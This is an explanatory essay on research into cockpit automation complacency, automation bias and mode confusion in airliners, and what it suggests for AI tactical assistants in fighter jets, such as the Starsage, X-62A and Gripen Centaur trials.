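# Automation complacency and mode confusion in airline cockpits as evidence about AI assistants for fighter pilots

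## What did airlines automate, and what would an AI assistant do in a fighter?

Cockpit automation takes over part of a pilot's work, such as steering the aircraft, setting engine power or working out the route. Airliners have had simple autopilots since before the Second World War. The larger change came in the 1980s with the glass cockpit, in which computer screens replace most dials and a flight computer can fly the planned route. Pilots of these aircraft spend most of a flight watching machines do what pilots used to do by hand, and psychologists and accident investigators have spent some forty years studying the problems this causes. This research is newly relevant to air forces because software has begun to offer tactical advice to fighter pilots.

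In *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, Olson (2001) calls the pilot's new job supervisory control. Olson was a US Air Force major writing at the service's staff college. Following the engineer Thomas Sheridan, he describes a pilot who plans, instructs the automation, monitors it, steps in when necessary, and learns from the experience.

### From climb to approach

At the gate, the crew types the route into the flight management computer, which has a keypad, a small screen and a worldwide database of navigation points. The computer calculates fuel, timing and economical altitudes from the route, the winds and the aircraft's weight. The screen shows about twelve lines at a time, and the rest is in menus. The computer follows entries literally. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, meant to fly to a beacon named Rozo and entered the letter R. In the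 database, R stood for a different beacon, near Bogotá. Olson recounts that the aircraft turned away from the airport while descending among mountains and hit the ground.

Pilots fly the takeoff by hand. As the aircraft climbs, the flight director displays bars on the main flight display to show the pitch (nose up or down) and bank (wings tilted left or right) that the computer recommends. The flight director does not move the control surfaces, so the pilot flies to keep the aircraft symbol on the bars. Once the pilot engages the autopilot, it moves the control surfaces to follow the same guidance. The autothrust, which Boeing calls the autothrottle, sets engine power. It usually holds a fixed thrust during the climb and a chosen speed later.

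Now air traffic control tells the crew to fly a heading of 180 degrees. Working through the computer's menus would be slow, so the pilots use the mode control panel, a row of knobs and buttons below the windscreen. One pilot dials 180 into the heading window and presses the knob. Pressing it switches the autopilot from following the computer's route to holding the dialled heading. If the pilot only dials the number, the autopilot keeps following the route. A mode is a setting of an automated system that determines what a given input, display or target value will make it do. The mode annunciator, a strip at the top of the main flight display, shows the active modes. It is the crew's best evidence of what the automation is doing, because the position of a knob shows only what somebody asked for.

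In cruise, the autopilot follows the route for hours while the pilots do little except watch. It can disconnect if the data it depends on fail, as it did on Air France 447 over the Atlantic in 2009.

The descent is busier. Controllers assign altitudes for crossing particular points, and the crew enters them in the flight management computer. When the autopilot is following the computer's vertical profile, the aircraft levels off at the altitude on the panel or the restriction in the computer, whichever is higher, so the pilots have to keep both in mind. If the controller then changes the runway and the crew enters the new one, some flight management computers delete every altitude restriction, because their designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing from the opposite direction. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, the controller still expects the crew to meet the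 deleted restrictions.

On approach, the autopilot picks up radio beams that mark the runway's centreline and the descent path, and it changes modes by itself as it captures each one. Pilots still make most landings by hand, but in very poor visibility the automation has to fly because the approach requires more precision than a human can give. Olson cites research showing that automation shifts work more than it removes it. In what researchers call clumsy automation, the cruise, which was already easy, gets easier, and the crew has more typing to do near the airport, where they were already busiest.

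### Four stages of help

Comparing airline automation with an AI assistant in a fighter requires a common scale. A widely used one, published in 2000 by the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, divides the help a machine can give into four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

The autopilot and autothrust carry out actions. The flight director belongs to the choosing stage, since it recommends a pitch and bank for the pilot to fly. The flight management computer covers several stages. It gathers position and wind data, interprets them to forecast fuel and arrival time, and chooses a path and speed within the limits the crew entered. The mode annunciator fits the stages least well, because it supplies information about the automation rather than about the aircraft or its surroundings.

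Airliners also carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, that completes the first three stages in seconds. It collects signals from nearby aircraft, predicts which of them will come too close, and instructs the pilot to climb or descend. In most airliners the pilot then flies the manoeuvre. TCAS is probably the airline cockpit system most similar to a combat AI assistant, but a large difference is that the aircraft it tracks are not trying to fool it.

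The consequences of a mistake depend on which stage is automated. A pilot can reject a bad recommendation if there is time to recognise it as bad. When the system also carries out the action, the aircraft has already begun to manoeuvre, and the pilot has to notice the mistake, understand it and undo it.

### Names for the failures

Research on airline crews has produced a vocabulary for these mistakes, and much of the later argument depends on keeping the terms apart.

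| Term | Meaning | Example from the cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| Automation complacency | Checking an automated system less often than its failure rate and the stakes warrant, so that the crew misses a failure or notices it late | After months of flawless level-offs a crew stops watching them, and sees late that the autopilot has climbed through its assigned altitude. |
| Automation bias | Using an automated cue in place of looking for and weighing the other available information | A pilot accepts the computer's fuel forecast without comparing it with the gauges. |
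| Omission error | Failing to respond to a problem because the automated aid did not report it | The computer deletes an altitude restriction without an alert, and the crew descends through it. |
| Commission error | Following an automated instruction or recommendation that other available information contradicts | A crew shuts down an engine because of a fire warning, although every other reading from that engine is normal. |
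| Mode confusion | Believing that the automation is in one mode when it is in another | Near Strasbourg in 1992, in Olson's account, an A320 crew tried to set a descent angle of about three degrees, and in the active mode the entry commanded 3,300 feet per minute. |
| Automation surprise | An event in which the automation does something the crew did not expect, or does not do what they expected | At Nagoya in 1994, as Olson tells it, a copilot engaged the go-around mode by accident, and the autopilot trimmed the nose up while the pilots tried to land. |

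Automation bias is a way of using information that results in omission and commission errors. Olson uses these terms more broadly, with "omission" meaning any failure to intervene and "commission" meaning any incorrect control action. He reports that automation has made omissions more common and commissions rarer. This trend therefore does not measure how often crews follow bad automated advice.

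Mode confusion is a false belief about which mode the automation is in, and it often leads to automation surprise, an event that catches the crew off guard. The crash at Nagoya, which killed 264 people, involved both. But a crew can be surprised without mistaking the mode. After an engine failed on a China Airlines Boeing 747 off San Francisco, the autopilot held the wings level by applying more and more control force, and nothing on the displays drew attention to this. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the inputs needed to hold level flight surprised them, and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet before they recovered.

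### Advice and flying in the combat trials

A combat AI assistant is software that interprets a tactical situation and recommends actions to a fighter pilot, who may accept or reject them. Software that flies the fighter raises different problems for the person on board. News reports tend to confuse the two kinds of software, partly because the trials combine them.

The trial closest to pure advice took place in August 2025, during a joint exercise of the US Air Force and Navy. Fighter pilots normally get much of their picture of a battle by radio from an air battle manager, who watches radar and other sensor feeds and directs several aircraft at once. In the trial, pilots of F-16s, F/A-18s and F-35s consulted Starsage, a system from the American company Raft with a separate software agent for each pilot. Autonomy Global's *Fighter pilots take directions from AI in Pentagon’s groundbreaking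 test* reprints an account by Fox News Digital. When the pilots checked in, Starsage compared their reports with a simulated sensor feed and with the Air Tasking Order, the day's plan of missions, and announced that the required number of aircraft were airborne. When the pilots later asked for a threat assessment, Starsage answered with a "picture call", a brief summary of enemy formations, here a single group of five aircraft. A human battle manager monitored each scenario, and pilots could ask for human direction.

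In the exchanges that Fox describes, Starsage gathered and interpreted information but never recommended a turn or a shot. That is a more modest role than the one suggested by headlines such as Semafor's *US fighter pilots try taking directions from AI for the first time* (2025). The claim that decisions shrank from minutes to seconds comes from Raft's chief executive, Shubhi Mishra. Fox gives no count of right and wrong calls, though the Air Force has looked at accuracy, among other things, in its own battle-management experiments, which are the subject of Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

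The X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses as a flying laboratory, has mostly tested software that flies the aircraft. In late 2025 it received a simulated warning of an incoming surface-to-air missile and evaded without the pilot's control, according to Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026). A Lockheed Martin executive told reporters that the pilot "didn't have to do anything". Participants in the project, called Have Remy, described a more staged test to Aerospace America. Lockheed Martin developed dozens of AI agents, engineers tried them in simplified and randomised simulations, and at least five went on to about half a dozen live flights. The crew took off by hand, picked an agent and a scenario on a tablet and pressed "go". The agent flew until it had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded the safety limits, and then the crew took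 back control.

The agents did some things that the people on board found strange. To turn left, one of them banked right and pushed the nose away, where a pilot would have banked left and pulled, and the crew floated in their seats through a wide outside turn. In airline terms that is an automation surprise, and a pilot without a test card might well have taken it for a malfunction. The project was testing whether behaviour trained in simulation would carry over to a real aircraft, and some scenarios were impossible to survive, so the flights do not show how well the agents would protect a pilot. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the X-62A, again flown by software, made 27 intercepts of a real T-38 jet over eight flights, using live infrared data.

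Sweden's trials combined the two roles in one cockpit. Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, Saab made three flights over the Baltic in a Gripen E fighter with Centaur, an AI agent from the defence company Helsing. Airframer's *Centaur AI guides Gripen E through autonomous Baltic combat* (2025) mentions a safety pilot on standby. Centaur flew the manoeuvres for missile combat beyond visual range, and on the third flight its opponent was a Gripen D with a pilot aboard. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* and Breaking Defense report that Centaur cued the human pilot to fire simulated weapons. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* says it issued "fire commands", which leaves the pilot's part less clear. If TWZ and Breaking Defense are right, Centaur chose and flew the flight path itself but only recommended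 the use of weapons. The pilot would then have to supervise the flying while judging whether to follow the recommendation to fire.

A test in a business jet offers a cleaner comparison. FlightGlobal reports that 24 students of the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 through safety scenarios with and without advice from a Stanford University tablet assistant, which searches manuals and checklists for guidance on a fault. The assistant deals with broken systems, not enemies. The researchers were still analysing the results.

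It is not yet clear what AI assistants future European fighters will carry. France and Germany gave up the joint aircraft at the centre of the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in June 2026, according to *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026). Work on the FCAS data network continues, according to UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to disputes among industrial partners*, but there is no longer a joint cockpit for an assistant. *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet* (Kington, 2026) reports that the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) of Britain, Italy and Japan, which Germany may join, won a £4.6 billion development contract in July 2026. Its aircraft is due in 2035, and 24tv.ua's *Великобритания, Италия и Япония выделили 4,6 миллиарда фунтов на истребитель шестого поколения* lists AI for processing sensor data, supporting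 the pilot's decisions and working with drones, but names no particular assistant.

### Why look to airlines at all

Airlines have produced extensive evidence. Olson put the accident rate at under two per million departures, but airlines fly so much that even rare failures accumulate. Investigators publish their findings, and researchers can put working airline pilots in a simulator and make the automation fail on purpose. The trials with fighters have so far consisted of one exercise on a simulated sensor feed and a few short series of test flights, and press accounts of them do not include how often a pilot accepted bad advice.

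Olson studied only transport aircraft and had no data from fighters, but he concluded that the problems extend to "all current and future highly automated military systems". He reasoned that supervising any automated machine makes similar demands on attention and knowledge. He also relied on the finding that coordination between crews and automation breaks down mostly under high workload, under time pressure and in unfamiliar situations. A fighter pilot in combat would face those conditions for much of the fight, while airline crews face them only occasionally.

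## Why do crews stop checking automation that usually works?

A pilot can look closely at only one thing at a time, so checking that the autopilot is holding its altitude takes time away from the radio, the weather or entering a new route. If every check finds the altitude correct, checking starts to seem like a poor use of time, and the pilot looks instead at whatever is changing. Psychologists who study automation complacency mostly describe it as this shift of attention, so a complacent crew may be working very hard on something else.

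The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified this problem in 1983. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) summarises her argument that companies install automatic control because it does a job more reliably or more cheaply than a person, then ask the person to check that it is working. The person also has to stay skilled, because somebody who could not do the job would not know what to look for and could not take over if the machine failed. Bainbridge's argument was persuasive, but researchers took about ten years to produce the effect in a laboratory.

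### Three tasks and an engine monitor

In 1989, Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone asked people to watch a simulated air traffic control display for aircraft on course to collide. Some participants had an automated aid that pointed out the conflicts, but it failed twice in the two-hour session, once early and once late. The researchers expected the aided group to miss conflicts that unaided people would catch. That group was slower to notice the early failure, but it detected the conflicts about as well as the unaided group.

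Those participants only had to watch the display. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave people competing tasks. Forty people took part in two experiments on a PC-based flight simulation, each completing four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, participants had to steer to keep a marker on target, manage the fuel in a set of tanks, and monitor engine gauges, all at the same time. An automated system also monitored the gauges and dealt with most of the malfunctions. When it missed one, the participant had to notice and respond.

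The monitor caught 88% of malfunctions throughout for some participants and only a little over half throughout for others. For the rest, it switched between these levels every ten minutes. Participants whose monitor switched detected 82% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 33% for those whose monitor stayed the same. This difference took about 20 minutes to appear. In the second experiment, participants had no task besides watching the gauges, and they caught about 97% of the malfunctions the monitor missed, regardless of how reliable it was.

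The 97% detection rate rules out hard-to-read gauges as the explanation. People could see the malfunctions when they looked, but they looked less when they had two other jobs to do. The 33% rate is more surprising because it includes people whose monitor missed nearly half of all malfunctions, which gave them no good reason to think it dependable. It seems that people can stop watching an aid closely just because it has performed the same way for long enough, even if it performs rather badly.

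No airline would install a monitor that missed one malfunction in eight, so the experiment left open what happens with equipment that almost never fails. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested something closer to that by having the monitor fail only once in a session. About half of the participants who were also doing the other tasks noticed the failure. This figure is a share of people who each faced one failure, while the 33% is a share of many failures, so comparing the two doesn't show that rare failures are easier to catch. One miss also reveals little about a person's checking habits, because someone who checks at sensible intervals can still be looking elsewhere when the failure happens.

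### Pilots, controllers and drivers

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure it. The 1993 volunteers worked at a personal computer and were not airline crew, but the experts included general-aviation pilots, who also missed failures on much the same tasks.

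Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) ran an experiment closer to real work, in which experienced, fully qualified air traffic controllers used an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. While the aid worked, the controllers performed better and found the job less demanding. When it failed to flag a conflict, they detected that conflict less often than when they had no aid. Eye-tracking showed that the controllers who missed it had looked at the radar display less. Thackray and Touchstone had been looking for this result.

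Research on cars has found roughly similar effects. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reviews studies of cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead and of automation that takes over most of the driving. With both, drivers who took up other tasks had poorer situation awareness than in manual driving, meaning that they knew less about what was happening around them and what was likely to happen next. According to the review, a driver using cruise control still has to attend to the road, whereas a driver in a highly automated car is free to do something else. But findings on partly automated cars are mixed, according to Vasta and Biondi's *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (2025). Some earlier studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on, and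 others did not. Also, a driver who picks up a phone has chosen a distraction, whereas the tasks that compete for a pilot's attention are usually part of the job.

### When the machine does more of the job

The automated monitor in the 1993 experiment did little except watch gauges. Cockpit automation also recommends and carries out actions, so it matters whether people cope worse with a failure when the machine had been doing more. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more within one of the four stages of help or worked at a later stage.

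Few of the experiments reported comparable effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1, where performance always gets worse as automation increases, to +1, where it always gets better. While the automation worked, performance improved with more of it, with an average correlation of +0.51 across 16 experiments. When the automation broke down and people had to do the job by hand, the average was −0.34 across nine experiments. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased, with an average correlation of −0.29, though less consistently. Five experiments found a loss, four found no change and two found a gain. Onnasch and colleagues call the overall pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther.

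Their most interesting result comes from the six experiments in which the added automation went beyond interpreting a situation and recommended what to do about it. The correlation there was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. The researchers suggest that people stay more aware of a situation when they choose their own actions than when a machine chooses for them. If so, an important difference between the combat trials is that Starsage described enemy formations and left the decision to the pilot, while a cue to fire, of the kind reported from the Gripen flights, is a recommendation.

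The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The figures for individual experiments imply that only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and Manzey co-wrote both. The ranking method is also coarse, because it ignores the size of statistically significant differences and counts all other differences as ties. It records no effect for the experiment with air traffic controllers, although Metzger and Parasuraman had reported poorer detection when the aid failed.

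Students were the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments. The three with experts fitted the general pattern, but three is not many. More fundamentally, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, so experimental data are an unreliable basis for deducing how people will perform in a complex workplace. They would prefer to build up design principles from research in such workplaces, and airliners and fighters are both complex. The direction of the lumberjack effect is believable, since the results of nine experiments on breakdowns tend in that direction and there is a sensible reason for it, but the correlations should not be read as forecasts for a cockpit. They also concern automation that stops working. An assistant that keeps running but gives bad advice may lead the pilot into a different kind of mistake.

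### When a check is worth its cost

All of these studies treat a missed failure as the person's fault. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this in *Attention and complacency* (2000). To catch every failure on one instrument, a crew would have to watch it constantly and neglect the rest of the aircraft. A crew that divides its attention sensibly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. To show that a crew was complacent, a researcher has to establish how often they should have checked and show that they checked less often than that.

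A simple calculation gives the idea. Let c be the cost of a check, including whatever the pilot neglects while making it. Let p be the chance that the check catches a failure, and L the loss that catching it would prevent. The check is worth making if

p × L > c.

Suppose c is 1 and L is 1,000. Checking then breaks even at p = 0.001, or one failure caught in a thousand checks. If the crew would catch only one failure in ten thousand checks, each check prevents an average loss of 0.1, which is less than c, so they should spend the time on something else. If they would catch one in a hundred, each check prevents an average loss of 10. Since p is the chance of catching a failure, it also depends on how good the check is. A glance that reveals only half of the failures present is worth making only if failures are twice as common as they must be to justify a check that reveals them all.

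The same reasoning gives a best interval between checks. Suppose that failures arise at a rate of f per minute and that each one costs d for every minute it goes unnoticed. Checking every T minutes costs c/T per minute. A failure waits T/2 minutes on average for the next check, so unnoticed failures cost f × d × T/2 per minute. The sum of these costs is lowest when

T = √(2c / (f × d)).

If the manufacturer makes the system four times as reliable, f falls to a quarter and the best interval between checks doubles, so a crew that checks half as often has adjusted correctly. That crew will also take twice as long, on average, to notice each failure, and would look complacent in an experiment that recorded only detection times. Moray and Inagaki argue that rarely checking a reliable system may be the best available policy.

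This is a good objection, and it fits the effect of workload in the 1993 experiment. People caught nearly every malfunction when they had only the gauges to watch, but with two other tasks running, each look took attention away from those tasks. The effect of constant reliability is harder to explain this way. Averaged over the groups, the monitor missed about as many malfunctions when its reliability was constant as when it varied. If those malfunctions justified enough looking to catch 82% of them when reliability varied, it is hard to see why they justified so much less when it was constant. Perhaps a monitor whose reliability varies deserves extra looks, because each one also helps the participant learn how well it is currently working. Or perhaps the people with a constant monitor did check too little. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to know how much a missed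 malfunction matters compared with a lapse in steering or fuel management. They could then work out the best rate of checking and compare it with what people did.

Airlines can at least put a rough value on L, which may be the aircraft and everyone aboard. If L is a million and c is still 1, a check is worth making if it catches something once in a million times. Rare checking is then hard to defend, unless checking more would take time from another task on which lives also depend, as it often would during an approach.

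The pilot also has to know p, and personal experience is a poor guide to small probabilities. If a pilot has seen the autopilot level off correctly 300 times in a row, the true failure rate could still be 1%, because at that rate a perfect run of 300 would happen about one time in twenty. To rule out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, the pilot would need a perfect run of about 3,000. A crew that relaxes after a few good months has therefore seen much less evidence than it probably thinks. The problem is worse if an air force retrains a combat AI assistant between deployments, because the pilot's good experience with the old version is only partly evidence about the new one.

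### The argument over the word

Moray and Inagaki wanted better proof of complacency, but Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel doubted that the concept was scientific. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), they used complacency as their main example of a "folk model", an explanation that sounds right because it is familiar. They argued that the concept replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into parts that researchers can measure. They also thought that no observation could prove it wrong, and that people stretch it to cover situations it wasn't meant for.

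Suppose an accident investigator writes that a crew flew through its assigned altitude because they were complacent, and the only evidence of complacency is that they flew through it. The word then explains nothing, and it may discourage anyone from asking what else the crew was doing or what the displays looked like at the time. Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, made a similar complaint about Parasuraman and Manzey's model, which links complacency to biased attention and a loss of situation awareness. He called such models circular and recalled that the psychologist John Flach had warned of the problem some 15 years before the model appeared.

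In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who had devised the four stages of automation, defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation against the same criticism. They argued that many experiments support these ideas, and that researchers can measure them separately from the performance they are supposed to explain. Complacency is closely related to trust, and the 1993 experiment allows a similar defence of it.

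The defenders have the better argument about whether complacency can be tested. Thackray and Touchstone looked for the effect and did not find it, which could hardly happen if the idea fit every result. The competing-tasks explanation could also have failed in 1993. If people who had only the gauges to watch had also missed two-thirds of the malfunctions, that would have been strong evidence against it.

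The critics are right about how the word "complacency" is used outside the laboratory. An investigator has only one crew and one outcome, whereas Parasuraman and colleagues knew when each malfunction occurred, controlled how much other work people had, and could compare groups. Even so, in their 1993 study they inferred changes in attention from the number of malfunctions people detected, and they were careful to put "complacency" in quotation marks in the title. The experiment with controllers went further by recording where people looked as well as what they missed.

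Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to focus less on inferred states of mind and more on characteristics of performance. Defenders of the concept of complacency could accept most of that without giving up much, because they can establish complacency from performance. They can measure how often a pilot looks at a gauge, how long the pilot takes to respond and what the pilot does in the meantime, and compare these measurements with a calculated rate of checking.

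Hollnagel and Dekker have since widened the critics' case, arguing that their whole field treats people as unreliable machine parts, when systems mostly work because people vary what they do and so make up for gaps in the design. By that reasoning, a rule forcing crews to check every automated system on a fixed schedule could do harm, because it would take away their freedom to attend to whatever the designers had not foreseen. That is a fair warning about remedies, but it does not explain why people caught only 33% of the monitor's misses when its reliability was steady, compared with 82% when its reliability changed.

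This dispute affects what air forces should record in the fighter trials: when the assistant was wrong, whether the pilot looked at the underlying sensor data before acting, and what else the pilot had to deal with in those seconds. Without those records, "the pilot trusted the system too much" would be the same empty explanation that Dekker and Hollnagel complained about.

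## Why do pilots miss what an aid leaves out and follow it when it is wrong?

A pilot with an aid that warns of engine trouble can keep scanning the gauges and treat the aid's messages as a second opinion, or can wait for a message and act on it. Waiting is easier, and it works as long as the aid is right. When the aid is wrong, a pilot who waits may miss a problem it didn't report (an omission error) or act on an incorrect message (a commission error).

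The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied this automation bias with NASA's Ames Research Center during the 1990s. They tested airline pilots on a task close to real flying and students on a task simple enough to allow precise measurement.

### A fire warning without a fire

In the pilots' experiment, crew members from glass-cockpit airliners flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes went wrong. One planted failure was a false engine-fire message. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), virtually all the pilots shut down an engine because of the message, even though they had been reminded of five other indicators of an engine fire.

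When the pilots later explained their decisions, they were also likely to remember cues that they would have expected to see but that had never appeared. The message may have led them to misread the displays at the time, or they may have filled in the missing cues afterwards. Either way, a pilot's own account is poor evidence that the pilot checked anything. This is a problem for anyone evaluating a combat AI assistant by asking pilots in a debriefing why they followed it.

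The shutdowns are harder to interpret. An airliner can usually land on one engine, but an engine fire may destroy the plane if the crew ignores it, so a cautious pilot might shut down the engine without being sure the fire was real. Each pilot also made only one decision about a false warning. To find out how often people follow bad advice, researchers needed a task they could repeat many times.

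### Eighty students and a hundred events

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes such a task. Eighty undergraduates at computers used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press one button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and another whenever a gauge went into its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

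There were 100 events, spread over eight trials of a little more than eight minutes each. The aid handled 88 of them correctly, failed to announce six and gave wrong directives on the other six. The researchers told the students who had the aid that it could make both kinds of mistake, but that the gauges and the map were always right. These are the average results per student:

| Measure | With the aid | Without the aid |
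|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled properly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed, of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Both groups faced the same six unannounced events on the same displays, but students missed an average of 2.44 with the aid and 0.18 without it. This is good evidence that having the aid caused most of the omissions. Commission errors were even more common. Only one student followed none of the six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

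These students underrated the aid's reliability. On average they estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, and their estimate for the accuracy of its directives was about the same. They followed the aid over gauges they knew were always right, even though they believed it was wrong nearly one time in five.

The students' answers to a questionnaire suggest a different explanation. Those who agreed that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map followed more of the wrong directives, with a correlation of 0.66. But they answered after using the aid for more than an hour, so some may just have been describing what they had done. The aid does not seem to have freed much attention for other work, since students who had it steered no better than the others and found the task no easier.

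The students with the aid still did better overall. The averages imply that the aid led each student to give about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. If these rates held for other versions of the aid, it would stop being useful once it mishandled more than about a fifth of events. This estimate is rough because the students without the aid scored 99% on those 12 events and only 82% on the other 88. The 12 may have been easier, or Skitka may have scored them more leniently, so the loss could be smaller than it appears.

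The calculation also counts every mistake as equally bad. If a mistake on one of the 12 faulty events were more than about 1.8 times as bad as a mistake on an ordinary one, the students would have been better off without the aid. In a cockpit the ratio could be far higher, since forgetting a routine radio call usually does little harm and shutting down a healthy engine may do a great deal.

### Did they look at the gauges?

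A student who followed a wrong directive might not have looked at the gauge, or might have looked and believed the aid anyway. Skitka tried to separate these possibilities by giving 70 other students a written scenario that included both the aid's advice and the gauge readings. The students imagined flying an airliner, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing.

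Each student decided 18 times which engine to shut down. Skitka varied how reliable the computer and the gauges each were, and how far away the nearest airport was. The students mostly followed the more reliable source. When the two were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference for the computer. Some students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges, but these leanings cancelled out.

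The students weighed the evidence sensibly when they had it in front of them, so Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they do not check. This is plausible, but the scenario removed most of what makes checking difficult. The students had no joystick to hold steady, and the researchers had told them exactly how reliable each source was. The study shows that people can weigh an aid against a gauge under these conditions, which are easier than those in flight.

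Later experiments found that people make commission errors for different reasons. Some check only part of the information that would show the aid is wrong. Others see the contradictory information but discount it. Still others look straight at it without taking it in, which could also help explain why pilots remembered cues that weren't there.

This last possibility makes verification, which means checking an automated output against an independent source, harder to measure. An eye tracker would count a glance at the right gauge as a check even if the pilot learned nothing from it. To find out whether someone verified a recommendation, researchers therefore have to record both where the person looked and what they did next, and they should plant some errors that a proper check would reveal.

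### When following the aid is sensible

Ideally, a pilot relies on an aid as much as its accuracy in the present conditions justifies, which is called calibrated reliance. A pilot who does this with a good but imperfect aid will still sometimes make a mistake by following it, so counting how often people follow wrong advice does not show whether they rely on an aid too much.

Suppose that a pilot knows one of two engines has failed and has to decide which. Each is equally likely to be the bad one. The aid is right with probability r, the pilot's own check is right with probability a, and one being wrong does not make the other more likely to be wrong. There are two ways for them to disagree. The aid can be right and the pilot wrong, which has probability r(1 − a), or the pilot can be right and the aid wrong, which has probability a(1 − r). Given that they disagree, the probability that the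 aid is right is

r(1 − a) / [r(1 − a) + a(1 − r)].

This is more than one half whenever r is greater than a. So if the two possible mistakes are equally bad, the pilot should follow the more accurate source, as most students in the engine scenario did.

When a pilot's own check disagrees with an aid that is right 94% of the time (r = 0.94), like the one in the experiment with 80 students, whether the pilot should follow the aid depends heavily on how accurate the check is. If the check is always right (a = 1), the aid is wrong every time they disagree. If the check is right 80% of the time (a = 0.80), the aid is right in about 80% of disagreements, and a pilot who always overrules it will usually be wrong. An observer who saw only the other 20% would see a pilot who follows the aid going against the evidence, and might call it bias.

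This defence doesn't apply to the 80 students, who knew that the gauges, which were easy to read, were always right. Even if they had misread the gauges 3% of the time, the aid would have been right in only about a third of the cases where it disagreed with their reading.

The students' behaviour is easier to defend if they never looked, because the formula applies only to someone who has checked and found a disagreement. About 6% of the aid's directives were wrong, so a student who checked them all would have made about 16 checks to find each mistake, and every check took attention from the joystick. By the previous section's reasoning about the burden of checking, skipping some checks might have been sensible in a laboratory task with little at stake. A pilot about to shut down an engine has more at stake, so a few seconds spent on the other indicators would be worthwhile.

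The false fire warning also breaks the assumption that both possibilities are equally likely, since most engines are not on fire. Suppose that before the message the chance of a fire was 1%, with r at 0.94 and a at 0.80 as before. If the message reports a fire and the pilot's check finds none, the chance that there is a fire is

(0.01 × 0.94 × 0.20) / (0.01 × 0.94 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.06 × 0.80),

or about 4%. With equal chances beforehand it would have been 80%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how a warning of something rare can be much less trustworthy than the accuracy of the warning system suggests. Even at 4%, shutting down the engine would be right if ignoring a real fire were more than about 25 times as bad as losing a healthy engine. The shutdowns in the simulator are therefore weaker evidence of bias than they first seem. The false memories are more troubling, because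 a pilot who thinks the other cues were present cannot weigh their absence.

The other assumption likely to fail is that the pilot and the aid make independent judgments. A pilot who reads the aid's answer first may see what it has led them to expect. The pilot and the aid may also rely on the same sensor. If a combat AI assistant uses a faulty radar track to identify an aircraft as hostile, and the pilot confirms this on a display that uses the same track, the pilot has not independently checked the identification.

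A simpler test of reliance avoids most of these assumptions. Someone who knows how accurate an aid is, and can ignore it without penalty, should not do worse on average with it than without it. The 80 students passed this test, since the group with the aid scored higher overall. To apply the test, researchers have to include correct advice, wrong advice and no advice, in a mix that resembles what people would meet in practice.

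### A second person, training and accountability

Airliners have two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka's group tested whether a second person would also catch the aid's mistakes. They used the same kind of computer task with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student steered and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch for events and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a copilot's other duties.

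Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that the pairs were just as likely as the solo students to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong directives. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events, or about 31%. If two people each had a 31% chance of missing an event and checked independently, both would miss it only about 10% of the time, so the pairs were evidently not checking independently. The arithmetic problems may have kept the second student too busy, or each student may have left the watching to the other. Skitka cites earlier research in which people working in groups made more than twice as many errors when spotting brief flashes as people working alone.

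Two students who have just met are a poor substitute for an airline crew. In a companion simulation at NASA, two-pilot crews also made these errors, so a second pilot does not eliminate them. No pilots flew the simulation alone, so it does not show how much a second pilot helps.

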